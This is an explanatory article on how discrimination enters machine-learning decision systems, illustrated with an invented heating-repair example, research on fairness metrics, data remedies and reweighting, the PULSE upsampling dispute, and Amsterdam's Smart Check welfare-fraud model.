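# When an Algorithm's Objective or Use Must Change to Remedy Discrimination

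## Where discrimination can enter an algorithm

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an organisation's use of a computer system to select, rank or score people unfairly disadvantages members of one race, sex, age group or other protected group. Tax authorities use such systems to pick returns for audit, welfare offices to pick claims for checking, hospitals to find patients for extra care, and employers to sift applicants. Most of these systems use machine learning. Developers run a program that fits a statistical model to past cases, and the organisation applies the model to new cases.

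The remedy for an algorithm that treats groups unequally depends on which part of the system is at fault. The usual diagnosis is "biased data", which Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, thought too broad to guide a repair. They identified six sources of harm, from the state of the world that the data record to the way people use the finished product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists nine. Where to draw the lines between these categories is partly a matter of taste. The parts of a system are easiest to see in a small, invented example.

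### The parts of a decision system

A hypothetical city has 2,000 ageing rented flats. Half are home to families from the ethnic majority (group A) and half to families from an immigrant minority (group B). The housing department has enough crews to visit 500 flats before winter and repair the heating for free. It wants an algorithm to choose the 500.

The department first states its goal in ordinary words: nobody should spend the winter without heat. Even at this stage, a goal can favour one group. If the department had set out to protect the value of the housing stock, crews would have gone to the larger and more expensive flats, where group A lives, and better records would only have sent them there more reliably. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) discuss a real case from American college admissions, where a university tries to enrol the strongest students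 for the least financial aid. It can split a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student's tuition into four discounts for wealthier applicants who will pay the rest, and gain $240,000 over four years. In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International argues that even "flawless" data will yield discriminatory results if the prediction goal directs scrutiny at marginalised people.

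The developers need a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will predict, because no database directly records whether a flat is cold. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that turns "creditworthiness" into the probability of a missed loan payment. The housing department has years of calls to the city's complaints line, so its developers choose "a tenant complained about the heating this winter". This is a proxy target, a measurable substitute for the quantity that matters. If families in group B don't report cold flats because they speak little of the official language or fear the landlord, the records understate their need. Label bias is a gap of this kind, between the recorded target and the truth, that differs between groups. An American health-care algorithm had the same fault because it used patients' costs as a proxy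 for their need for care.

New York's 311 service, which takes residents' reports of non-emergency problems, is a close parallel. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) used age, value, boiler type and management to predict which of about 140,000 residential buildings would have heating or hot-water violations in the winter of 2016–17, then compared the predictions with tenants' complaints. The model predicted violations in 19,317 buildings where nobody complained, and no violations in 7,498 where somebody did. The first group tended to be in neighbourhoods with higher unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English, and the second in neighbourhoods with higher rents and incomes. The predictions are a weak benchmark, because the model was only about 75% accurate and some buildings in the first group may have had adequate heat and hot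 water. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) instead estimates how quickly residents report an incident after it occurs. For comparable incidents, the reporting rate in downtown Manhattan was three times the rate in Queens.

Writing about hiring in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) identified the choice of target variable as a source of discrimination. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define "good" by something measurable, such as sales figures or length of stay. In the *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared jointly for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, they pointed out that reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and that each definition can have a larger or smaller effect on protected groups. Passi and Barocas later described three ways a target can lead to discrimination.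 The quality it measures may be unevenly distributed across the population. Records of that quality may be less accurate for some people, as arrests are a racially skewed record of crime. Or the available information may predict it less well for one group. The choice of target often goes undebated. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator for comparing models built on two different targets, technical staff tend to take the target as given, while managers do not realise how much the choice matters.

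Discrimination can also enter through the training data, the past cases from which the program fits the model. Suppose the department's archive holds 9,000 records of flats in brick blocks, where group A lives, and 1,000 of flats in subdivided houses, where group B lives. The model's predictions will be less accurate for subdivided houses because it has so few examples of them. Boston had a similar problem in 2012 with StreetBump, a smartphone app that detected potholes as people drove. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* reports that the app understated the damage in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer residents owned smartphones.

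The loss function is a formula that measures the model's mistakes, and training searches for the model with the lowest average loss. Minimising an average favours the group that supplies most of the records. Suppose group A supplies nine tenths of the records and group B supplies the rest. An adjustment lowers the loss by 2 points on every group A record and raises it by 15 points on every group B record. Group A's records lower the average by 1.8 points and group B's raise it by 1.5, so the average falls by 0.3 and the training program keeps the adjustment.

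The finished model gives each flat a score between 0 and 1, but it can distinguish between flats only as finely as its data allows. If the city knows the age of every boiler in the brick blocks but has only a building-wide average for the subdivided houses, all the flats in a subdivided house get the same score, including one whose boiler has failed. Barocas and Selbst call this a problem of granularity. Their example is an employer who judges applicants by the reputation of their college, which reveals little about the skills of people who had little chance of attending a famous one.

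The threshold turns scores into decisions. With 500 visits available, the threshold might be 0.55, and flats that score above it are flagged. Because group B's scores rest on building averages, they cluster between 0.4 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.55 excludes many cold flats that a threshold of 0.45 would include. Group A's scores spread more widely, so its worst flats score well above 0.55.

The last place discrimination can enter is the algorithm's use. The following year, the department gives the same scores to the office that looks for illegal subletting, on the theory that neglected flats are often overcrowded. A flag that used to bring a plumber now brings an investigator, and subdivided houses get most of these visits, although no one has changed the model. People can also skew a system by how they respond to it. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is*, a summary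 of a thread by the computer scientist Deborah Raji, gives the example of Kentucky judges, who were more likely to override a recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was black.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law distinguishes two ways of disadvantaging a group. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, the comparison is with how the discriminator treats or would treat others. The housing department would discriminate directly if it fed ethnicity into the model and let that input lower group B's scores.

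Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule that applies to everybody puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Under the British Act, such a rule is unlawful unless whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. American employment law has a related test of business necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry gives the example of an employer who fires everyone shorter than five foot ten. Most of the people this rule affects are women, even though it doesn't mention sex.

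The height rule also shows why deleting race or sex from the data does not help much. Other inputs carry the same information. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance partly encodes race. Evolv dropped the variable, but Barocas and Selbst report that other companies kept using it. In the invented city, the type of building would reveal ethnicity almost perfectly, and the complaint records would understate group B's need whether or not anyone had recorded a family's origin.

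Discrimination can also come from sources other than an algorithm's inputs. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) identifies two technical causes of unequal outcomes: a statistical link between the protected characteristic and the target variable, and a difference in how accurately the model works for different groups. The second cause was at issue in a 2022 interim ruling on software that monitored students during exams. The Institute held that using the software could amount to indirect race discrimination if its face detection worked less well on dark skin.

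### Counting the errors

Suppose inspectors later visit all 2,000 flats and find out which ones had broken heating. The department can then draw up a confusion table, which compares the algorithm's flags with the inspectors' findings.

| | Group A: heating broken | Group A: heating works | Group B: heating broken | Group B: heating works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 200 | 550 |
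| All flats | 200 | 800 | 400 | 600 |

The base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The other measures are calculated by division. Lighthouse Reports used the first four to analyse a real system in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, except that it reported the share of flags that are wrong, while the table gives the share that are right.

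| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone for whom the outcome is not true | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 10% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are right | rightly flagged ÷ flagged | 60% | 80% |
| Miss rate | missed ÷ everyone for whom the outcome is true | 25% | 50% |

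The city flags both groups at the same rate, with 250 visits to each. Yet half of group B's families with broken heating wait through the winter, compared with a quarter of group A's. If the same figures came from a fraud check, with "broke the rules" in place of "heating broken", an honest member of group A would run a 12.5% risk of a needless investigation, compared with 8.3% in group B, so group A would have the grievance. Which error matters depends on whether a flag helps or harms the person flagged.

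The measures also constrain one another. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of flags that are right and *m* for the miss rate. Then

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* × (1 − *m*).

For group A this gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%, as in the table. If the city improved its service to group B until *r* and *m* matched group A's 60% and 25%, group B's false positive rate would rise to 33.3%. As long as base rates differ and the model makes mistakes, making the groups equal on some measures makes them unequal on others. *Mirror, Mirror* describes theorems of this kind, which set off much of the technical research on fairness.

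Few cities can inspect every flat, and a department that tested its model against complaint records instead would get a different table. Suppose 150 of the 200 overlooked families in group B never rang the complaints line, while every other family with broken heating did. The 150 would be recorded as having working heating, and group B's miss rate would be 50 in 250, or 20%, which looks better than group A's. Passi and Barocas warn that when training and test data share the same faulty labels, the model's mistakes do not show up in its performance figures.

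Even an accurate table does not settle the legal question. In an interview with the Eindhoven university magazine (Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*), Weerts explained that fairness measures can show that an algorithm selects more men than women, and by how much, but not whether the difference is justified or who should be compared.

### Data remedies and redesign

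A data remedy changes only the training examples. Developers collect more examples, correct them, rebalance them or give some more weight. A redesign changes the target variable, the objective, the decision rule or the scope of use. The objective is what developers make the system as a whole maximise or minimise, and it includes the target variable, the loss function and any constraints. The scope of use is the people, decisions and settings to which an organisation applies the system.

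Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two imaginary colleagues. One is building a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other is training a model on human ratings of job candidates and notices that it seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve because the new ratings come from the same kind of raters as before.

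The housing department has both kinds of fault. More records from subdivided houses would improve predictions about them, and boiler data for each flat would help distinguish a flat with a broken boiler from those around it. But more years of complaints would still omit the problems that tenants don't report. Redesigning the algorithm would not be enough either, because a model with an excellent target can still predict it badly for a group with few records.

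The line between changing the data and redesigning the algorithm is sometimes only a convention. Counting each group B record nine times in the training data is arithmetically the same as multiplying its loss by nine in the objective, though the first is classed as a data remedy and the second as a redesign. A new target may also require new data. A city that wants to predict what inspectors find instead of what tenants report needs inspection records, which are scarce. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) assembled 9.6 million resident reports from New York covering 139 types of problem, but had only about a million government inspection ratings, covering five types.

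## What better data can and cannot repair

Developers who find that an algorithm treats groups unequally usually try to improve its training data first. Some researchers think nearly all of the fault lies in the data. The best-known argument over this view took place on Twitter in June 2020 and concerned a program called PULSE.

### The dispute over PULSE

PULSE, a program developed by researchers at Duke University, turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. Many faces look the same once blurred, so the program has to pick one. It searches the faces that StyleGAN, an existing image generator, can produce until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. When a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. The news site VentureBeat reported that it also rendered Muhammad Ali as white and gave Samuel L. Jackson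 blond hair.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data for PULSE's bias. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote, in an exchange that the online magazine The Gradient recorded. StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and LeCun predicted that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." LeCun answered that he had never meant to. He listed five causes of bias (the data, the input features, the model's architecture, the objective and how people deploy the system) but maintained that the data were to blame in PULSE.

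LeCun's tweet has a good argument behind it. In older systems, engineers chose by hand which image features the model would consider, and their choices could favour one group. A modern neural network learns its own features from raw pixels. LeCun thought that choosing one standard type of network over another would not make a system favour certain kinds of people. If so, the bias most likely comes from the training examples.

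The history of face analysis also supports him. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. According to the summary in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021), the programs were up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. Companies can retrain such models on a wider range of faces, and IBM built a new dataset partly from Bollywood films. Models with better data give better results on darker faces, according to *Prospect* magazine.

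Gebru's objection was partly about harms that accuracy does not prevent. Miceli and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system that works equally well on everybody can still help a government persecute a minority. They also discuss Facebook's "real name" policy, under which the company's algorithm failed in 2015 to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as real and cancelled their accounts. More Indigenous names in the training data would probably have prevented many of these mistakes, but would not have shown whether Facebook needed such a policy.

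LeCun's narrower claim, that the data explain what PULSE did, can be tested. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator on pictures that were 80% dogs and 20% cats. They then shrank 500 pictures of dogs and 125 of cats to 8 by 8 pixels and had PULSE restore them. It turned 101 of the 125 cats into dogs and 10 of the 500 dogs into cats. With a generator trained on 80% cats, it turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and one of 500 cats into a dog. Reversing the data reversed the bias, as one would expect from LeCun's remark about Senegal.

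The training data had four dogs for every cat, but PULSE nearly eliminated cats from its output. Jalal and colleagues explain how that can happen. Suppose that, on appearance alone, a blurred picture is twice as likely to show a cat as a dog. Because dogs are four times as common, the odds are still two to one that it shows a dog (0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2). If no picture is ever more cat-like than this, a program that always chooses the likelier animal will never draw a cat. The researchers also tried posterior sampling, which picks at random among the possible images in proportion to their probability. With the same training data, it turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats. These similar counts represent 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs.

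In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) compared five methods on human faces. They trained each method on about 20,000 faces, more than 80% of them white, and again on about 87,000 faces spread almost evenly over seven racial categories. They then used a classifier to estimate how often the restored face seemed to be of a different race from the original. With the balanced data, this share fell from 68% to 36% for a method called DDRM, but only from 65% to 59% for PULSE. It barely changed for posterior sampling, from 33% to 31%. Some of the improvement may be due to size, since the balanced set was more than four times as large.

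Even with balanced data, none of the five methods passed a statistical test of equal treatment. PULSE also developed a new bias. When Laszkiewicz and colleagues gave it pictures too blurred to reveal anyone's race, the version trained on balanced data produced almost only faces that the classifier labelled Southeast Asian or Latino Hispanic. The Duke team's paper, *PULSE* (2020), lists possible causes of bias other than the training set: the generator, the search procedure, and a constraint that keeps the search among realistic-looking images.

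### Design choices that shift the errors

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker (2021) gave the fullest reply to the view that bias is a data problem. Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, accepted that most real datasets contain many examples of a few common kinds of case and few examples of the rest. But she argued that developers' later decisions determine how much this imbalance harms a model's performance on the rare ones. She compared training a model to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere.

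Hooker's evidence concerns choices that developers make for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as compressing a model to fit on a phone. Engineers do this by deleting some of the model's internal connections or storing its numbers less precisely. Overall accuracy may hardly change, but she and her colleagues found that the losses fell disproportionately on groups that were rare in the data, because the compressed model preserved its performance on the most common features. Networks also learn rare and difficult cases late in training, so a developer who stops early to save time loses accuracy mostly on those cases.

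Privacy protection can have the same effect. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, usually by capping each record's influence on the model and adding random noise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose work Hooker cites, found that these measures reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

All of these effects start from an imbalance in the data, so LeCun could reply that balanced data would remove most of them. Hooker answers that developers can rarely balance their data, because they must know in advance which characteristics cause the problem and have complete labels for those characteristics and every possible proxy. A hospital with a million images may have neither. But it can run a compressed and an uncompressed model on the same images and have people inspect the cases where the outputs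 differ, which requires no labels for race or sex. Hooker argues that changing the model is often more feasible than comprehensive labelling, although she does not want developers to ignore the data.

### Noise, bias and variance

Whether more data will help also depends on why the model makes its mistakes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

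error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible model for the available inputs. In the housing example, building-wide averages that hide a broken boiler create noise. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error from a model too simple to fit the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to points on a curve. Variance is the error that comes from chance in which past cases were sampled, since a different sample would have produced a somewhat different model.

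More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new information about each case reduces noise. The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise, so a developer who wants to close it needs to know which of the three is causing it.

As training examples are added, error usually falls and then levels off. Suppose the error is 0.10 + 2/√*n* in group A and 0.16 + 2/√*n* in group B, where *n* is the number of training records from that group.

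| Records from each group | Error in group A | Error in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.200 | 0.260 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.06 |

Collecting more data from both groups can greatly reduce the errors for each without narrowing the gap between them. If the developers start with 10,000 records from group A and 400 from group B, the errors are 0.12 and 0.26. Collecting 9,600 more records from group B cuts the gap from 0.14 to 0.06, but collecting more data of the same kind will not remove the rest. A more flexible model might close the remaining gap if it comes from statistical bias, but if it comes from noise, the developers need to measure new variables.

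The developers could also make the errors equal by throwing away 9,375 of group A's 10,000 records, which would raise its error to 0.10 + 2/√625, or 0.18, the same as group B's. This is called levelling down, and it makes group A worse off without helping anyone. Chen and colleagues proved that when two groups differ in noise, a model can equalise their expected errors without new information only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions. They thought sacrificing accuracy in this way was hard to justify in medicine, where a wrong prediction can be disastrous.

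Their experiments suggested that more data could close some gaps but not others. When a model predicted book review ratings, its average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and they projected that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the difference. When a model used American census data to predict who earned over $50,000, increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in miss rates between men and women by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data, this gap would still be about 4 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates would stay at roughly 8 points.

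The researchers also looked for groups for whom new information might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. They suggested that the available facts explained managers' pay better for men than for women, and that a finer classification of managerial jobs could reduce the gap.

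A group's size is a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for its members. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes on 25,879 patients, 71% of them white. The model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3% of the total.

All of this assumes the recorded outcome is true. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in the labels, so their method would not detect the housing department's unreported cold flats.

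### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of missing people and wrong labels by deliberately damaging datasets. They used seven datasets popular in fairness research. Five are tables on income, reoffending, violent crime, employment and credit, and two are collections of medical images. They split the income data by sex and again by marital status, which gave eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

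To create underrepresentation, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed the labels of 20%, 80% or all of the group's members who had a favourable outcome, such as a high income or good credit, to unfavourable. In the medical data, the "favourable" label was the presence of a condition, since it brings treatment. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

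The table shows the gap between the groups' miss rates in percentage points, using logistic regression for tabular data and neural networks for images. The last column measures how well the other inputs predict group membership, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction. Inputs that predict it are called proxies for the protected characteristic, and are distinct from proxy targets.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed | Strength of proxies |
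|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Income: unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending: African Americans | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime: non-white | 33 | 30 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment: non-white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Credit: aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays: women | 1 | 3 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions: dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

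Removing four fifths of the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference in any of the eight comparisons. Changing one fifth of the group's favourable labels significantly widened the gap in four of them. Removing the group entirely significantly widened the gap in only two cases, for women in the income data and women in the X-ray data.

Proxies help explain why wrong labels do much more damage in some datasets than in others. If the model can infer from the inputs who is a woman, it can learn from the altered labels that women seldom earn much, while its predictions for men stay the same. It cannot confine the error to one group when the inputs carry little information about group membership. In the employment data, the wrong labels led the model to miss more employed people in both groups, so the gap between them stayed small even though the predictions got worse. Removing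 the inputs most closely tied to group membership weakened the effect of label bias, most clearly where proxies had been strong.

Ceccon and colleagues concluded that when labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data, but the evidence for this is thin. With 20% of labels changed, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the average improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Their broader finding is better supported, though it is hard to reconcile with results from face analysis. The most likely explanation is that the facts which predict a high income are similar for men and women, so a model can learn to predict women's incomes from men's records, while a network trained on few dark faces has less relevant data to learn from. Another caveat is that the researchers'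 "original data" may already have contained label bias, as crime records often do.

They proposed that anyone who publishes a dataset should attach a "data bias profile" with three measurements: how unequal the groups are in size, how much better a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in one group than in the other, and how strong the proxies are. The profile can indicate a likely problem but cannot prove that labels are wrong because, as the researchers acknowledge, biased records of two similar groups can look just like accurate records of two different ones. They advise considering several possible target variables and saving scarce, carefully labelled records of disadvantaged people for testing the model.

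### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some labels are missing because of the organisation's own decisions. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the work only of people it hires. Researchers call these selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, showed that an organisation can look fair in such records when it is not.

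Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 in each group are reliable, meaning they would repay. The bank lends to 500 people in group A, of whom 450 repay, and to 200 in group B, of whom 180 repay. Its records show a 90% repayment rate for both groups. But 75% of the reliable applicants in group A got a loan, compared with 30% in group B. The records don't identify the other 420 reliable applicants in group B, and ten more years of lending on the same terms would not reveal them. If the bank used only its borrowers to calculate the share of reliable applicants it had approved, it would get 100% for both groups, because it approved every borrower.

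The bank could use a model to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out that the resulting error in each group's estimate equals the group's rejection rate multiplied by the model's average error on its rejected applicants. Suppose the model understates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups. The estimated repayment rate is then 5 points too low for group A, where 50% were rejected, and 8 points too low for group B, where 80% were rejected. Two groups that repay at the same rate would seem to differ by 3 points, even though the model's average error on rejected applicants was the same for both.

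To find out more, the bank has to lend to some people it would otherwise have turned down. This collects data, but it also changes the decision rule, and the bank loses money whenever one of those people defaults.

### What no dataset can equalise

Suppose a developer has true labels, plenty of records and a good model. Some differences between groups will remain if their base rates differ. Researchers usually write the formula from the heating example with *p* for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are right, FNR for the miss rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

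FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from the definitions. Among *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and the algorithm correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of incorrect flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

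In a hypothetical example, an algorithm has a PPV of 75% and a miss rate of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 20% and 50%. In the first group it finds 120 of the 200 true cases and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 5%. In the second it finds 300 of the 500 true cases and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500 people, a rate of 20%. An innocent person in the second group is four times as likely to be flagged, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the algorithm misses the same share of true cases.

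Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, in a paper on predicting reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 that also covers approximate equality. Chen and colleagues state the general version for a calibrated score. In a calibrated score, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome. A score that is calibrated in every group cannot also equalize several error measures across groups at once unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

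The formula shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, when base rates differ, an algorithm that finds some true cases and makes some wrong flags cannot have the same PPV, miss rate and false positive rate in both groups. It can match any two of the three, at least at some levels. An organisation can still flag equal shares of both groups, or reduce errors in both. In the example, better data that raised the PPV to 95% and cut the miss rate to 10% would lower the false positive rates to 1.2% and 4.7%, narrowing the gap from 15 points to about 3.5. Better data can therefore make the conflict much less serious, but while the conflict lasts, someone has to decide which measure matters most as part of designing the system.

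The *p* in the formula also depends on who recorded the data. In the heating example, the complaint records would put group B's base rate at 25% instead of 40%.

### Reweighting the data and reweighting the loss

During the argument over PULSE, LeCun suggested training the network on equal numbers of examples from each category as a remedy. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied, "But that's also an algorithmic choice," and arithmetic supports his point.

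Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. If a developer gives each record *i* a weight *wᵢ*, the quantity to minimise becomes

(*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *wₙLₙ*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*)

where *Lᵢ* is the model's loss on record *i*. When the weights are whole numbers, this is also the plain average over a dataset that contains *wᵢ* copies of each record. In the earlier example, the training program kept an adjustment that lowered the loss by 2 points on each group A record and raised it by 15 on each group B record, because group A had nine times as many records. With nine copies of each group B record, every 18 points saved on group A cost 135 on group B, and the program rejects the adjustment.

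Weighting the loss is equivalent to changing the data even when the weights are not whole numbers. Valdrighi and colleagues use this fact to estimate errors among rejected applicants from data on accepted ones. They weight each accepted applicant by how common such applicants are among the rejected, divided by how common they are among the accepted. The weighted average over accepted applicants then equals the plain average over rejected ones. The method fails for kinds of applicants the bank never accepts, because there is nobody to weight.

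Reweighting also adds no information. Nine copies of a record have nine times the influence on the model but describe only one flat, so group B in the earlier example would still have only 400 different records and the high variance that results. All nine copies would also repeat any error in the record's label.

Reweighting changes whose errors count for more. Jalal and colleagues proved that, for any division of people into separate groups, some set of weights makes posterior sampling equally likely to restore an image to its correct group, whichever group that is. With two groups, the weights are equal. Once cats and dogs carry equal weight, a program that picks the likelier animal will draw a cat from the earlier blurred picture, which looks twice as likely to have come from a cat. If 80% of the animals it meets are still dogs, it will be wrong two times out of three on pictures like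 this one. The program will make fewer mistakes on cats but more on dogs, and more in total. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing how to trade one group's errors against another's, even when the developer changes only the training data, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate.

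## A data remedy put to the test: Amsterdam's welfare checks

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to the city's investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the welfare department began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would take over the caseworker's initial review.

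The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted Smart Check to outperform caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much have to pay back the excess. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

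### The model and its first results

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that might reveal them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

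The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. These are selective labels because they exclude applicants whom caseworkers approved without investigation. More than half of the cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that audited the system. Sennay Ghebreab, whose laboratory at the University of Amsterdam advised the city, warned that a model trained on such records would reproduce caseworkers' past biases.

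The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

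Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse calculated several measures for the original model from totals the city supplied. The totals are not perfect, as the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
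| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. These figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

City officials decided to equalise the false positive share. They reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. They thought the share of flags that are wrong measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

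Their choice does not give every blameless applicant the same protection. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate. With base rates of 47% and 60%, a false positive share of 14% in both groups would mean wrongly flagging 26% of blameless Dutch applicants and 35% of blameless non-Dutch ones. The choice of measure matters much less among ordinary applicants, because few of them need investigating. If the base rates were 4% and 6%, equal shares would mean almost equal rates.

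### How the city reweighted the cases

The city then reweighted its training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, it did the opposite.

In an invented example, the archive has 100 cases from each group. Caseworkers labelled 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones as worth investigating. The developers give a weight of 5/6 to those 60 non-Western cases and to the 60 Western cases labelled not worth investigating, and a weight of 5/4 to the other cases. Each group now counts as 50 cases worth investigating and 50 not, so nationality no longer predicts the label, and inputs that merely reveal nationality are less useful to the model.

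In the city's tests, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted, and also closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city did not try to correct any other disparity, and the one between men and women remained. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

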